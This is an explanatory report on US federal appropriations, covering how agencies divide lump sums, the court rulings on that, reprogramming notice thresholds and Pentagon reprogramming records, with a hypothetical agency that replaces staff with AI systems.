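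A change of classification is therefore by far the most likely explanation, but OMB does not confirm it in either volume. The later volume's introduction describes the object classes in the same terms as before. The 2025 changes to Circular A-11, which governed preparation of the fiscal year 2027 budget, may help explain this. OMB added guidance that financial transfers between different groups of funds do not create a legal liability for the government, and perhaps agencies began to label these payments differently as a result. The timing fits, but the entry for this change doesn't mention object classes or retirement benefits.

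The change distorts the broadest total in the tables. OMB estimated $865.2 billion for all personnel compensation and benefits in 2025, and the actual figure was $656.3 billion. Someone who compared only those totals would think the government had spent 24 percent less on personnel than estimated.

Reclassification does not explain every change in these accounts. Financial transfers in Other Defense–Civil Programs fall again in the 2027 request, from $180.0 billion to $42.6 billion, and this time no other class in the group rises by a similar amount. Looking for a gain in one class that matches the loss in another is a useful test for reclassification, but when none matches, the fall could have several causes, including a change in law or in how the government funds retirement.

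### A $100 million line before and after automation

Suppose an agency has a $100 million line for checking benefit claims. It employs 500 people at an average cost of $160,000 each, including benefits, which comes to $80 million. The other $20 million goes to contracts. The agency then automates most of the checking, and 300 employees leave. The remaining 200 cost $32 million, and the agency spends the $48 million it saves on contracts for AI systems, bringing its contracts to $68 million.

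A year later, the agency has the systems spend half their time searching for old overpayments instead of checking new claims.

| | Before automation | After automation | After the change of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Personnel compensation and benefits | $80 million | $32 million | $32 million |
| Contractual services | $20 million | $68 million | $68 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
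| Machine time spent on new claims | None | 100% | 50% |
| Machine time spent on old overpayments | None | None | 50% |

The object-class figures clearly show the change from staff to contracts, with personnel costs falling by 60 percent and contract spending more than tripling. The figures then stay the same, even though half the automated work now serves a different purpose.

Real tables would be messier during the changeover. The 1999 rules count payouts for unused leave as salaries, so departures can temporarily raise code 11.1. Severance goes under benefits for former personnel. If employees left halfway through the year, the drop from $80 million to $32 million would also be spread over two years.

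The schedules cover whole accounts, so they would combine this line's figures with those for other lines. In a $1 billion account, the $48 million shift would be less than 5 percent of the total, and hiring or contract cuts under other lines in the same year could easily obscure it. Still, a reader who followed the account for several years would have a reasonable chance of noticing the changeover, and the agency might have to notify Congress separately about the staff cuts.

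If the agency bought the machines instead, equipment spending would jump in the year it ordered them and might then fall almost to its old level. The machines could run for years, with only maintenance, electricity and staff costs recurring in the tables. An agency with low equipment spending could therefore still have a lot of computing power.

Salary totals don't show when employees change tasks either, but a new task for people often requires other purchases. Inspectors who leave their desks need travel money, and employees who take up unfamiliar work may need training. These costs have their own codes, so a large change in human work can show up indirectly in the tables. AI systems could take on a new task with a change of instructions and no new purchases.

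A change in the mix of work might show up in computing charges if the agency pays by use. Suppose the whole $68 million covers such charges, and the new mix needs a quarter more computing. The bill would rise to $85 million, and the agency would have to cut another $17 million from staff to stay within the budget line. An outsider would see more money for contracts and less for staff, and would probably conclude that the agency had automated more work. Under a fixed-price contract, the table would show no increase if the extra use stayed within the contract's terms.

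## How much freedom does a lump-sum appropriation give an agency?

An agency with a lump sum may divide it however it likes among the purposes Congress wrote into the law. The tables that committees write to guide the division usually have no legal force, and since 1993 courts have mostly refused to judge whether an agency divided its money sensibly. Agencies still have a strong practical reason to follow the tables, because they must ask the same committees for money the next year.

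### The purpose statute and the necessary expense test

The purpose statute, section 1301(a) of Title 31 of the US Code, requires agencies to apply appropriations "only to the objects for which the appropriations were made", unless another law provides otherwise. Congress can't list everything an agency will need to buy, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reads the statute together with a rule about necessary expenses. Riccard and Fiorentino give the three steps that GAO uses to decide whether an agency may charge an expense to an appropriation:

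1. The expense must have a logical relationship to the appropriation. It has to contribute directly to a specific appropriation, or to an authorized function that a more general appropriation covers.
2. No law may prohibit the expense.
3. No other appropriation or funding scheme may already provide for it.

GAO decides case by case. It has never set a precise formula, because it thinks agencies differ too much for one to work.

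The Census Bureau, for example, receives a lump sum for current surveys. If it wanted to spend that money on software that sorts survey answers by occupation, the software should pass the first step because it would help produce statistics. It would also pass the other two steps unless another law prevented it. If the software were only for the 2030 census, it would probably fail the third step, since Congress funds periodic censuses in a separate paragraph. Software for screening visa applicants would fail the first step because it would not help produce statistics.

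The three steps don't help when the bureau wants to shrink one survey and expand another. Both surveys produce statistics, so the bureau may lawfully spend the money on either.

### When a committee's table is binding

Committees try to settle such choices in their tables, but a table or other detail outside the act becomes law only if the act incorporates it.

| Where the detail appears | Example | Does it bind the agency by itself? |
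|---|---|---|
| Text of the act | $2,001,000 for an employment policy commission, in the 1982 Labor Department bill discussed below | Yes |
| Committee table that the act makes mandatory | The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's operating money for 2026 | Yes |
| Committee table that the act does not mention | The division of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' $560 million for 2020 | No |
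| Committee report | Praise for a children's clinic program in the 1980s | No |
| Agency's justification or testimony | The Indian Health Service's descriptions of the same program | No |

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, applied this rule to a dispute over a Navy fighter in 1975. In their report on that year's defense appropriations act, House and Senate negotiators had told the Navy to develop a carrier version of the F-16, the fighter the Air Force had chosen. The Navy instead picked the F-18, which came from the design the Air Force had rejected. LTV Aerospace, which had offered the Navy three designs based on the F-16, protested that the Navy had ignored Congress. The Navy replied that LTV's designs were unsatisfactory, particularly in combat performance and suitability for carriers.

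The Comptroller General decided that the Navy had not broken the law, because the instruction appeared in the negotiators' report and not in the act. Antonin Scalia, then a federal appeals judge, quoted the central reasoning in *International Union v. Donovan* (1984). The Comptroller General wrote that Congress expects agencies to follow their budget estimates and the committee reports, but may prefer to leave them some flexibility and trust them to "keep faith". If Congress wants a restriction to bind agencies, it uses "explicit statutory language".

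### Donovan: an allocation of zero

In Scalia's own case, Secretary of Labor Raymond Donovan had given a program none of the lump sum that covered it. The program retrained workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. In fiscal year 1982, the Labor Department operated on a series of four stopgap laws. The first provided about $3.7 billion for the department's Employment and Training Administration to run five programs, including this one.

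Supporters of the program tried to make him fund it. A House amendment would have reserved $20 million, but it failed. The Senate rejected an amendment for about $98 million and passed one for $50 million, which was not in the final law. In December 1981 Congress added $25 million specifically for retraining and related help. The Secretary spent that sum as directed but still used none of the original $3.7 billion for the program.

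The United Auto Workers and five of its members sued. A district judge found the allocation unreasonably small and ordered the department to make up to $124 million available for training costs, extended benefits and administration. The appeals court disagreed. Scalia wrote that a lump sum lets an agency spend "among some or all of the permissible objects as it sees fit", so an allocation of zero was lawful. Congress's expectations mattered only if it had written them into the law. The failed amendments counted against the union because they suggested that members of Congress understood that nothing yet required the Secretary to fund the program.

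The union also cited earlier cases in which courts had stopped presidents from impounding (refusing to spend) money. Scalia replied that in those cases Congress had either reserved the money for a particular program or required the government to pay people who qualified. In addition, Secretary Donovan had committed the whole $3.7 billion. An agency may therefore move money between permitted programs, but that doesn't entitle it to leave the money unspent.

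### Lincoln v. Vigil: ending a clinical program

In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered an agency's decision to end a program. The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, started a pilot project for disabled children in 1978 with about $292,000 from its lump sum. The project became known as the Indian Children's Program. A staff of 11 to 16 worked from the Service's Albuquerque office and each month visited communities in New Mexico and southern Colorado and on the Navajo and Hopi reservations.

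Congress never mentioned the program in an appropriations act, although the Service repeatedly described it to the committees. In August 1985, when the program was serving 426 children, the Service stopped treating children through it and reassigned the staff as consultants to its programs across the country. Some of the children sued through their families, and the district court ordered the Service to restart the program. An appeals court upheld the order, relying partly on the program's many mentions in congressional records.

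The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. The Administrative Procedure Act normally allows people to challenge a federal agency's decision in court, and judges can strike it down if it is arbitrary. But the act makes an exception for decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", and Justice Souter, writing for the Court, held that the exception covers how an agency divides a lump sum.

Souter's main reason was that Congress provides lump sums so that agencies can "adapt to changing circumstances". Choosing between programs also requires judgments that agencies are better equipped to make than courts, such as whether a program will succeed, how well it fits the agency's other policies and whether there is enough money for it at all. The Court had already decided that courts normally could not review an agency's refusal to bring an enforcement case, and Souter saw the choice between programs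 as a similar decision.

He then looked for a law that took this choice away from the Service and found none. The Service's main spending statute allowed it to use its money for the "relief of distress and conservation of health" of Native Americans, which clearly covered helping disabled children nationwide. Telling Congress about the program every year had not created a legal duty to continue it. Congress had restricted the Service's lump sum when it wanted to. The 1985 appropriations act, for example, barred the Service from taking out new leases on permanent structures unless an appropriations act provided for them in advance.

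The Court also held that the Service did not have to publish a proposal and invite public comments before ending the program. It left open the families' constitutional claims, which the lower courts had not decided. Judges could not consider whether ending the children's program was reasonable, but they can still rule on whether an agency has spent money outside its legal purpose or broken an explicit restriction.

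The Service's decision largely moved the same small staff from treating children to advising other programs. The Service had about 12,000 employees by the time the Court ruled, so new duties for 16 people would be almost impossible to find in its totals.

### Did the Court invent a tradition?

Souter wrote that decisions about dividing lump sums were "traditionally regarded as committed to agency discretion". In *Second-Class Administrative Law* (2024), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, argues that this tradition did not exist. He had supported the ruling in earlier work.

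He points out that Souter cited nothing for the claim. The two sides had hardly discussed it. The government's briefs focused on whether the statutes gave a court any "law to apply", the usual test at the time, and several justices seemed skeptical of its argument. Scalia, by then a justice, suggested another approach in a question to the families' lawyer. The government's lawyer adopted it about a minute before the hearing ended, so the families' lawyer had no chance to respond.

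Lawrence searched older treatises and articles and found none that listed appropriations among the decisions courts refused to review. He found courts reviewing such decisions. In 1985, for example, a federal appeals court examined how the Labor Department had divided a lump sum for farmworker programs among the states, and upheld the division as rational. The closest he found to a tradition of refusing review was a handful of cases from the 1970s and 1980s in which judges doubted that they should review grant awards.

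Lawrence treats *Donovan* as a case about whether committee documents are binding, which is a separate question from whether a court may review an agency's choice. This seems to understate the case's importance, because Scalia's second reason for his decision was that judges were "eminently unsuited" to work out a reasonable distribution of money among social programs. The Supreme Court said something close to this nine years later. Still, one appeals court opinion doesn't establish a tradition, and Lawrence's account of the history is mostly convincing.

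The ruling's reach is also unclear. GAO counts an appropriation as a lump sum even if it covers only two programs, but some courts have applied *Lincoln* only where Congress gave the agency very broad discretion. Courts have also disagreed about whether the ruling covers an agency's general spending policies or only its individual funding decisions. Lawrence found that tribes had brought 37 percent, and prisoners 15 percent, of the published cases in which the ruling was an obstacle to review.

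The ruling could be a good one even if the history it relies on is wrong. In Lawrence's view, the best argument for it is that Congress already supervises annual appropriations. If the committees dislike how an agency divided its money, they can punish the agency in the next year's act, so there is less need for courts to intervene. A judge who overturned the division might also upset an arrangement that the agency and the committees had accepted.

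Lawrence replies that this argument works only for annual appropriations, since an agency with a permanent appropriation doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year. He also thinks courts and committees do different jobs, because an agency that might have to defend its choice in court has a reason to gather evidence and consider alternatives, while one that answers only to a committee has a reason to do whatever is politically convenient. As for expertise, judges already review contract awards, where the agency also chooses among competitors, and they can defer to an agency without refusing to hear the case.

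The argument for leaving the matter to the committees depends largely on how well informed they are. They knew about the children's program because the Service kept telling them about it. If an agency changes its work without telling anyone, the committees may not find out in time to respond.

### Why agencies usually have to care about the tables

The House Appropriations Committee explained the practical restraint in a 1973 report on defense spending, which Scalia also quoted. The committee accepted that the Pentagon could legally use an account for any program it covered. But it warned that if the Pentagon departed from its detailed justifications, Congress would lose confidence in its requests, which would "probably result in reduced appropriations or line item appropriation bills".

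Both threats are serious. A smaller appropriation affects the whole agency, including programs that had nothing to do with the dispute. A line-item bill takes away the agency's freedom by putting the committee's amounts into law. Allen Schick, a budget scholar whom Lawrence quotes, points out that the next round of appropriations is never more than a year away.

The retraining dispute shows that Congress can also act within the year. Less than three months into the fiscal year, it had provided $25 million that the Secretary could spend only on retraining, job search and relocation help. This was about a quarter of what the President had requested for the same purposes. Congress can correct an agency's choice, but it has to pass a law to do so, and the program may get much less than its supporters wanted.

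Committees also use their reports to get information from agencies. According to Lawrence, the House committee that praised the Indian Children's Program told the Service to include details of the program's funding in the next budget justification. Many appropriations acts also require an agency to give notice before it moves money between lines.

An agency can also limit its own freedom by issuing regulations that set standards for its funding decisions. A court can then hold it to those standards even where *Lincoln* would otherwise prevent review, as a federal district court did with the Department of Health and Human Services in 2018.

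### Two laws in 2025 without the usual detail

Congress did not pass regular appropriations acts for fiscal year 2025. In March 2025 it enacted Public Law 119-4, which funded agencies for the rest of the year, mostly by carrying forward the amounts and conditions from 2024. The law had no new explanatory statement, so the most recent tables for many accounts were a year old and reflected what the committees had wanted before the year's events and a change of administration.

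Under the reasoning in *Donovan*, the missing statement barely changed what most agencies could legally do. They still had to follow the totals, purposes and restrictions in the law. But the committees had not said how they wanted the 2025 money divided, so it was harder to accuse an agency of ignoring their wishes.

The second law, Public Law 119-21, gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion in July 2025. It was a reconciliation act, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass without the usual 60 votes to end debate. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had never before used reconciliation to give the Pentagon additional money.

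Congress divided the defense money into 13 sections and listed purposes and dollar amounts in each, rather than providing one lump sum. But some provisions did not specify which type of account, such as procurement or research, should receive the money, and there was no report or explanatory statement to connect them to budget lines.

The Pentagon had already planned for much of this money. In its fiscal year 2026 request, it counted on $113.3 billion from the act, based on an earlier House committee version. In June 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the request relied on "many items in the reconciliation package that simply are not in that bill".

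After the act passed, Wicker and his House counterpart, Mike Rogers, reportedly wrote to the Secretary of Defense to explain how their committees wanted the money spent and to ask for a spending plan by August 22. The Pentagon reportedly delivered a plan in October that covered about $90 billion, or 58 percent of the total. The plan was classified, so the public could not use it to check later spending.

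The missing detail also makes it harder to say what counts as reprogramming, because Congress and the Pentagon had not agreed on a full line-by-line plan. If the Pentagon moved money between two projects that fit the same provision, no public table would show the move.

Congress's annual check on this money is also weaker, because the Pentagon can commit it until September 30, 2029. But the Pentagon still needs Congress to fund the rest of its budget, and lawmakers used that power for 2026. The Navy had planned to pay for additional destroyers and a second Virginia-class submarine with reconciliation money. Congress disagreed and provided more for both through regular appropriations than the Pentagon had requested.

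### What the 2026 acts restored

The 2026 defense appropriations act, which the President signed on February 3, came with an explanatory statement, so outsiders could again compare requests with enacted amounts for individual programs. The Pentagon had requested about $70 million in regular appropriations for the F/A-XX, the Navy's planned next-generation fighter, and Congress provided about $970 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statement's funding tables did not include quantities, so they don't show how many aircraft Congress expected.

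The *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (2026), in the Congressional Record, covers a bill for the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies. Section 4 of the bill gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference".

A conference committee settles differences between House and Senate bills. The clause gives this statement the status it would have had if such a committee had written it, which is usually only that of guidance. In the LTV case, the Navy disregarded an instruction from a conference committee, and the Comptroller General found that the instruction was not binding. Section 4 therefore doesn't turn the tables into law, and a line is binding only if the act's own text makes it so.

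The statement is much more detailed for some accounts than for others. It divides $324 million for the Community Development Financial Institutions Fund, which supports lenders in poor communities, into six lines, ranging from $9 million for a small-loan program to $188 million for financial and technical assistance. Under the heading for the Treasury's departmental offices, it gives only one figure, $287.6 million. It directs the Treasury to maintain an Office of Tribal and Native Affairs but doesn't say how much to spend on it, so the Treasury could cut the office's budget sharply without departing from any amount under that heading.

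Congress wrote some funding tables into law for 2026, including those for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's operating money. If the agency departed from one of those amounts without legal authority, it would break the law as well as go against the committees' wishes. It could still decide how to use its staff and computers within each line, as long as the work served the line's purpose.

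## When must an agency tell Congress that it is moving money?

No single threshold applies across the government, because Congress sets reprogramming restrictions separately in each appropriations act. The Pentagon can therefore move money on its own authority in some cases where the Commerce Department would have to give Congress a month's notice.

The restrictions Congress places on civilian agencies usually bar them from spending money "through a reprogramming of funds" that has certain effects unless they first notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. An agency that skips a required notice is therefore spending money in a way the law does not allow.

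### Dollar thresholds

The table shows how much an agency may add to a line before it has to involve the committees.

| Agencies | Law | Threshold for adding to a line | What the agency owes the committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 2023 act | $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less | Notice 15 days ahead |
| State | 2024 act | $1 million or 10 percent, whichever is less | Notice |
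| Commerce, Justice, NASA and related agencies | 2026 act, section 505 | $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less | Notice 30 days ahead |
| Defense, for procurement and research | 2026 act and explanatory statement | $15 million or 20 percent, whichever is less | A request for approval |
| Defense, for operations and military personnel | 2026 act and explanatory statement | $15 million | A request for approval |
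| Treasury and others under the financial services act | 2026 act, section 608 | Set in section 608 | A baseline report within 60 days of enactment |

Riccard and Fiorentino quote the Homeland Security rule from section 503 of the department's 2023 act. The 2023 amounts probably still apply, because Painter's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) lists no change to section 503 when comparing the 2026 act with the preceding 2024 terms. The Defense figures come from the explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

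When a rule combines a dollar amount with a percentage, the percentage limits changes to small lines and the dollar amount limits changes to large ones. The next table shows the most an agency could add to lines of three sizes without crossing the threshold.

| | $5 million line | $100 million line | $1 billion line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | $500,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| State | $500,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
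| Section 505 agencies | $250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Defense procurement or research | $1 million | $15 million | $15 million |

Section 505 applies to the International Trade Commission, among other agencies, but does not define "program, project, or activity". If the term covers the five lines in the Commission's budget justification, the Commission would have to give notice before adding $600,000 to its $29.6 million line for industry and economic analysis, even though that is only about half a percent of its $122 million appropriation.

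Cuts to a line have a separate limit of 5 percent under section 505 and 10 percent under the 2023 Homeland Security rule. The Commission's import injury line has $44.8 million in 2026, so it could lose about $2.2 million before reaching the 5 percent limit. But the Commission's four other lines could gain only about $1.7 million in total without crossing their own thresholds. Whether a move required notice therefore depends on the lines that gained money as well as the line that lost it.

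Section 505 also covers the fees an agency collects and any money from earlier years that it can still commit.

### Changes that need notice at any amount

Some changes require notice even if very little money moves. The 2023 Homeland Security rule and section 505 share most of these triggers.

| Change | Homeland Security, 2023 | Section 505 agencies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or ending a line | Yes | Yes |
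| Adding money for something Congress denied or restricted | Yes | Yes, and also adding staff |
| Cutting staff | By 10 percent or more | By 5 percent |
| Relocating an office or employees | Not listed | Yes |
| Reorganizing or renaming offices or programs | Not listed | Yes |
| Contracting out work that federal employees do | Yes, and also new work that the President's budget assigned to them | Yes |
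| Using savings to change what Congress approved | Savings from staff cuts | Any general savings |

Congress later tightened the Homeland Security rule. Since 2024, according to Painter, it has barred the department from using reprogramming or transfers to create lines that Congress has not approved or to change the funding of grant programs. The administration asked Congress to drop both limits for 2026, and Congress refused. It also turned down a proposal to let the Coast Guard move up to $10 million between certain categories of its operating money.

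A separate provision covers reorganizations at Homeland Security. The Homeland Security Act gives the department a general power to reorganize, but Congress bars it from spending money to use that power without explicit authorization. For 2026, Congress authorized the department to dismantle its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, and the explanatory statement specifies where the office's programs and money should go.

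In a few cases, Congress also forbids a specific change or requires notice of it. The Coast Guard may not use its 2026 money to reduce the mission or staffing of its Operations Systems Center, or to contract out the work of its National Vessel Documentation Center. The Federal Emergency Management Agency must give ten days' notice before it pauses certain grants or training. The department must also report on any new pilot program before committing money to it if the program would use more than 10 full-time equivalents or $5 million, with some exceptions for information technology contracts.

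### Shifts inside a single line

Every trigger in section 505 and the 2023 Homeland Security rule applies to "a reprogramming of funds", so an agency first has to decide whether it is reprogramming. Shifts between object classes within one budget line count as reprogramming under GAO's definition, but Riccard and Fiorentino treat them as ordinary discretion.

For most shifts, the disagreement has no practical effect. Neither rule lists a change of object class as a trigger for notice. If an agency spends less on travel and more on rent within one line, it does not have to notify Congress under either definition.

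The definition matters when a shift has one of the listed effects. Suppose an agency dismisses 30 clerks and uses money from the same line to pay a company to do their work. The money moves from personnel compensation to contractual services. Under GAO's definition, the agency has reprogrammed money, so the contracting-out trigger applies. If the shift counts only as ordinary discretion, the agency could argue that it has not reprogrammed anything and does not have to notify the committees.

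GAO's definition fits the contracting-out trigger better. Contracting out moves money between object classes and often leaves the line's total unchanged, so the trigger would rarely apply if only shifts between lines counted. Much the same is true of staff cuts. In the earlier example of automated claims checking, staffing fell by 60 percent, far above either limit, while the line's total stayed the same.

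The argument is weaker for reorganizations. An agency can redraw its organization chart without moving money between lines or object classes, and it could plausibly claim that this is not a reprogramming under any definition.

Congress removed this uncertainty for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the 2026 act. The agency may not carry out any "workforce repositioning, restructuring, or reorganization" until it has notified the committees under section 505, even if no money moves. The act has no such sentence for the International Trade Commission.

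### Baselines and running totals

A percentage limit is hard to apply unless the agency and the committees agree on the starting figure. Section 505 does not specify one. Its clause on savings refers to programs "as approved by Congress", which suggests that agencies should start from the enacted amounts, including any breakdown of them in the committees' tables.

In the Congressional Record statement on the financial services act, the committees reminded agencies under the act that section 608 requires a baseline report within 60 days of enactment. The report must include complete organization charts showing how bureaus, divisions, services and offices report to one another. The charts should make a later reorganization much easier to spot.

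The same agencies must report their obligations within 45 days of the end of each quarter. But they have to report only the total for each appropriation, so the figures would not show a shift between two lines within it.

The law first made Homeland Security's staffing baseline explicit in 2026. The department sends the committees a monthly budget and staffing report, and Painter notes that the first report of the fiscal year is now the baseline for staffing changes under section 503. The House version of the provision, in the Congressional Record (2026), applied the baseline to "any program, project, or activity". Under that wording, cutting one line's staff by 10 percent would count as a staffing change even if the department hired as many people elsewhere.

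The baseline also leaves a gap, because any staff cuts the department makes before it sends the first report lower the baseline and do not count toward the 10 percent.

The Pentagon has the clearest rule on small moves. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee document, its thresholds are cumulative, so it must add together the amounts it moves into or out of a line over the year. For example, a research line that starts with $40 million has a threshold of 20 percent, or $8 million. The Pentagon could add $3 million twice on its own authority, but a third $3 million would bring the total to $9 million and require approval.

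Section 505 and the 2023 Homeland Security rule have no such wording. Both refer to "a reprogramming" that exceeds the limit. An agency could therefore argue that two additions of $400,000 to a large line, made months apart, each fall below section 505's $500,000 limit. The committees might well reject that argument, but the agency would not have notified them of either move, so they would first have to learn of both some other way.

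### Transfers between accounts

When Congress authorizes transfers, it usually caps the amount. In 2023 the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce could each transfer up to 5 percent of one appropriation to another, but no appropriation could grow by more than 10 percent through such transfers.

Both limits apply at once. An agency could transfer up to $50 million out of a $1 billion account, but only $10 million of that into a $100 million account. Homeland Security had to notify the committees 30 days before a transfer, twice the notice required for a reprogramming.

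Congress sometimes sets a separate limit for a particular transfer. In 2023, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services could transfer up to $455 million from two Medicare trust funds to the account that pays for running the program, according to Riccard and Fiorentino.

Congress also applies section 505 to actions other than ordinary shifts between lines. Under the 2026 act, the Patent and Trademark Office must send the committees a spending plan and follow the section's procedure before it uses fees above the amount Congress expected. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration must follow the same procedure before it reuses money left over from canceled commitments. Agencies must also follow it when they use the act's authority to move money to cover the cost of layoffs caused by the act's cuts.

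Many notice rules apply only to money from particular laws, so a reader has to know which law an agency's money came from to find out which rules cover it. *Public Law 119–86*, the 2026 Homeland Security act, provides no money for border security operations or for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Painter explains that Congress left several longstanding restrictions on those agencies out of the act, partly because a limit on the act's money would have no effect on an agency that received none.

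### How the Pentagon moves money

Under section 505, a civilian agency must notify the committees but does not need their permission. After the 30 days, it may legally go ahead even if they object, although it then takes the same practical risk as an agency that ignores their tables. The Pentagon must request approval for moves above its thresholds. It also uses "reprogramming" more broadly, to include transfers between accounts.

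The Pentagon's procedure begins with a baseline report on a form called DD 1414. The Department of Defense sent its *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) to the four defense committees (the appropriations and armed services committees of each chamber) with letters dated March 4, a month after the President signed the defense act and five months into the fiscal year. For each line, the report gives the amount in the Pentagon's printed justification, the changes Congress made and the resulting base. It also has columns for quantities, such as the number of aircraft.

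For example, the Pentagon requested $39.9 billion for the Army's "operating forces". Congress reduced this by $1.3 billion, so the base is $38.6 billion. Its changes include increases of $10 million for "AI integration" and $12 million for AI-enabled data analysis. Both increases are below $15 million, but the Pentagon still needs approval before reducing either, because the committees added the money for those specific purposes.

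During the year, the Pentagon can move money in four ways:

- Prior-approval actions. The Pentagon sends the defense committees a request on form DD 1415 and waits for them to approve it. This is the procedure for moves above the threshold and for cuts to items that Congress singled out.
- Internal actions. The Pentagon moves money without changing the purpose for which Congress provided it, as when it transfers cleanup money from an environmental restoration account to the Army. It records the move on a version of the DD 1415 but does not need the committees' approval.
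- Letter notifications. The Pentagon informs the committees by letter, mainly when it wants to start a small new program that falls below the threshold.
- Below-threshold actions. A military service or defense agency moves the money on its own authority and includes the change in a later report.

That later report is form DD 1416, which shows how the amounts for each program have changed since the baseline. The Pentagon sends it quarterly for procurement and research but once a year for operations and military personnel, so the committees may not learn of a small shift in operating money until long after it happened.

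### Fifteen million dollars between what?

The two main documents on the Pentagon's rules seem to differ on which moves count toward the $15 million threshold for operations. The Senate Appropriations Committee document applies it to the combined amount moved into or out of an operation and maintenance "line" in the O-1 exhibit. A footnote in the Department of Defense's baseline report applies it to moves "between budget activities", which are much broader categories.

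The Army's main operations account has only four budget activities:

| Budget activity | 2026 base |
|---|---|
| Operating forces | $38.6 billion |
| Mobilization | $0.5 billion |
| Training and recruiting | $5.4 billion |
| Administration and service-wide activities | $12.9 billion |

The operating forces budget activity holds two thirds of the money. The footnote's general rule would let the Army move much more than $15 million between purposes within that activity without approval, but the committees' wording would normally require approval if the two purposes had separate lines. The O-1 gives amounts at three levels, with budget activities at the top, so the two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by "line".

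The baseline report makes exceptions. The Army needs approval to move more than $15 million out of four groups of activities that the committees named: land forces, land forces readiness, readiness support, and basic skill and advanced training. The exception covers only money leaving those groups. For the reserves and the National Guard, the personnel threshold applies to moves between smaller categories called sub-activities.

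At the Pentagon, the meaning of "program, project, and activity" depends on the kind of spending. For the laws that govern automatic budget cuts, the committees define the term as the most detailed budget item in procurement and research, but as the whole account in operations and military personnel.

Merging budget lines can give an agency more freedom even if the threshold stays the same, because moving money among the merged items no longer counts as moving it between lines. In 2026 the committees accepted all 13 budget line mergers the Army requested but refused its request for higher thresholds.

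### What notices contain and who can read them

Section 505 requires an agency to notify the committees of a reprogramming but does not specify what else the notice must contain. A Pentagon request on form DD 1415 is more standardized. It identifies the budget lines that would gain and lose money, gives the amounts, and explains why one program needs the money and another can spare it.

The defense committees sometimes find these explanations inadequate. In the 2026 statement, they complained that they spend significant time waiting for more detail and justification after the Pentagon submits a request. They encouraged the Pentagon's financial officers to consult them about providing more detail with future requests.

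The Pentagon, the main agency that publishes its notices, posts the baseline report on its comptroller's website. Riccard and Fiorentino cite a page there for reprogramming in fiscal year 2021. The public record is incomplete because the committees put their changes to classified programs in a separate classified annex.

Among civilian agencies, Homeland Security comes closest to being required to publish its notices, because Congress requires that the reports the department gives to the appropriations committees be posted publicly. Congress strengthened this requirement in 2026 by providing that the department loses its authority to transfer or reprogram money if it fails to comply. The department can also lose that authority if it does not send the committees monthly estimates of arrivals at the southern border, or of the number of people it expects to detain and remove.

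It is less clear whether a reprogramming notice counts as a "report" that Homeland Security must post. If it does not, outsiders may have to look for the move in later budget justifications, where the past-year column shows only the final amount for each line. Moves into and out of the same line could cancel out and not show up there.

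## What have reprogramming records revealed, and what have they missed?

Reprogramming records show movements of money much more reliably than changes in an agency's work. In the two clearest cases of new work, officials had already announced the work. Most of the evidence comes from the Pentagon because civilian agencies publish few of their notices.

### Twenty-one years of Pentagon forms

In *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*, a Congressional Research Service report, McGarry (2020) counted 2,233 reprogrammings that the Pentagon carried out and published for fiscal years 1999 to 2019, or about 106 a year.

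| Type | Number | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1,168 | 52% | Moves that keep to the purpose Congress had in mind |
| Prior approval | 581 | 26% | Moves that need the defense committees' consent |
| Letter transfer | 357 | 16% | Transfers that Congress specifically authorized in law |
| Military construction and family housing | 125 | 6% | Building projects, including emergency work and cost increases |
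| "Reprogramming action" | 2 | 0.1% | Transfers for barriers on the Mexican border |

Internal actions and letter transfers make up 68 percent of the published actions, and by definition neither type moves money to a new use that the Pentagon itself chose. At most about a third of the actions could therefore record such a use.

The true share is probably lower, because an action can need prior approval just for being large. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action* (2025), a December request, states that its actions need approval because they use transfer authority, exceed thresholds, affect items of special interest to Congress "or initiate a new start". That sentence covers the whole request, so a reader has to check the individual entries to see whether any starts something new.

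The forms are most informative when the Pentagon is buying equipment. In fiscal year 2005, when reprogramming actions peaked at 198, it moved money to buy Predator drones, their missiles, and armor kits for Army vehicles. A reader of those forms could see what the military wanted more of and reasonably infer why.

Forms can also show problems in the program that gives up the money. In a March 2026 request, the Department of War (2026) offered $44.1 million from a military satellite communications program, explaining that the program had spent less than planned because the contract award slipped from May to July 2025. The same request would raise the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's line from $486.9 million to $686.9 million.

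McGarry's count has two important limits. It treats a request containing many moves as one action, and it leaves out below-threshold reprogrammings, which do change the purpose of the money under the Pentagon's definition. In one quarter of fiscal year 2018, the Air Force reported 128 of these in its unclassified research accounts alone, while the published total for the whole department that year was 68.

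According to McGarry, Congress added a percentage limit for procurement and research in fiscal year 2005 after reports that the Pentagon had been paying for war priorities with minor cuts to many smaller programs. Together, those cuts moved enough money for Congress to change the rule.

### The border-barrier transfers

The two odd entries in McGarry's table come from the best-known reprogramming dispute of recent decades. In 2019 and 2020, the Pentagon moved $6.3 billion in three steps to build barriers along the Mexican border.

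| Date | Amount | General transfer authority | Special transfer authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2019 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | None |
| May 9, 2019 | $1.5 billion | $818.5 million | $681.5 million |
| February 13, 2020 | $3.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

General transfer authority is a yearly allowance for moving money between the Pentagon's regular accounts, and special transfer authority was a similar allowance for war funding. The combined limit was $6 billion in each of the two years. The Pentagon also redirected $3.6 billion of military construction money to barriers under a separate emergency law.

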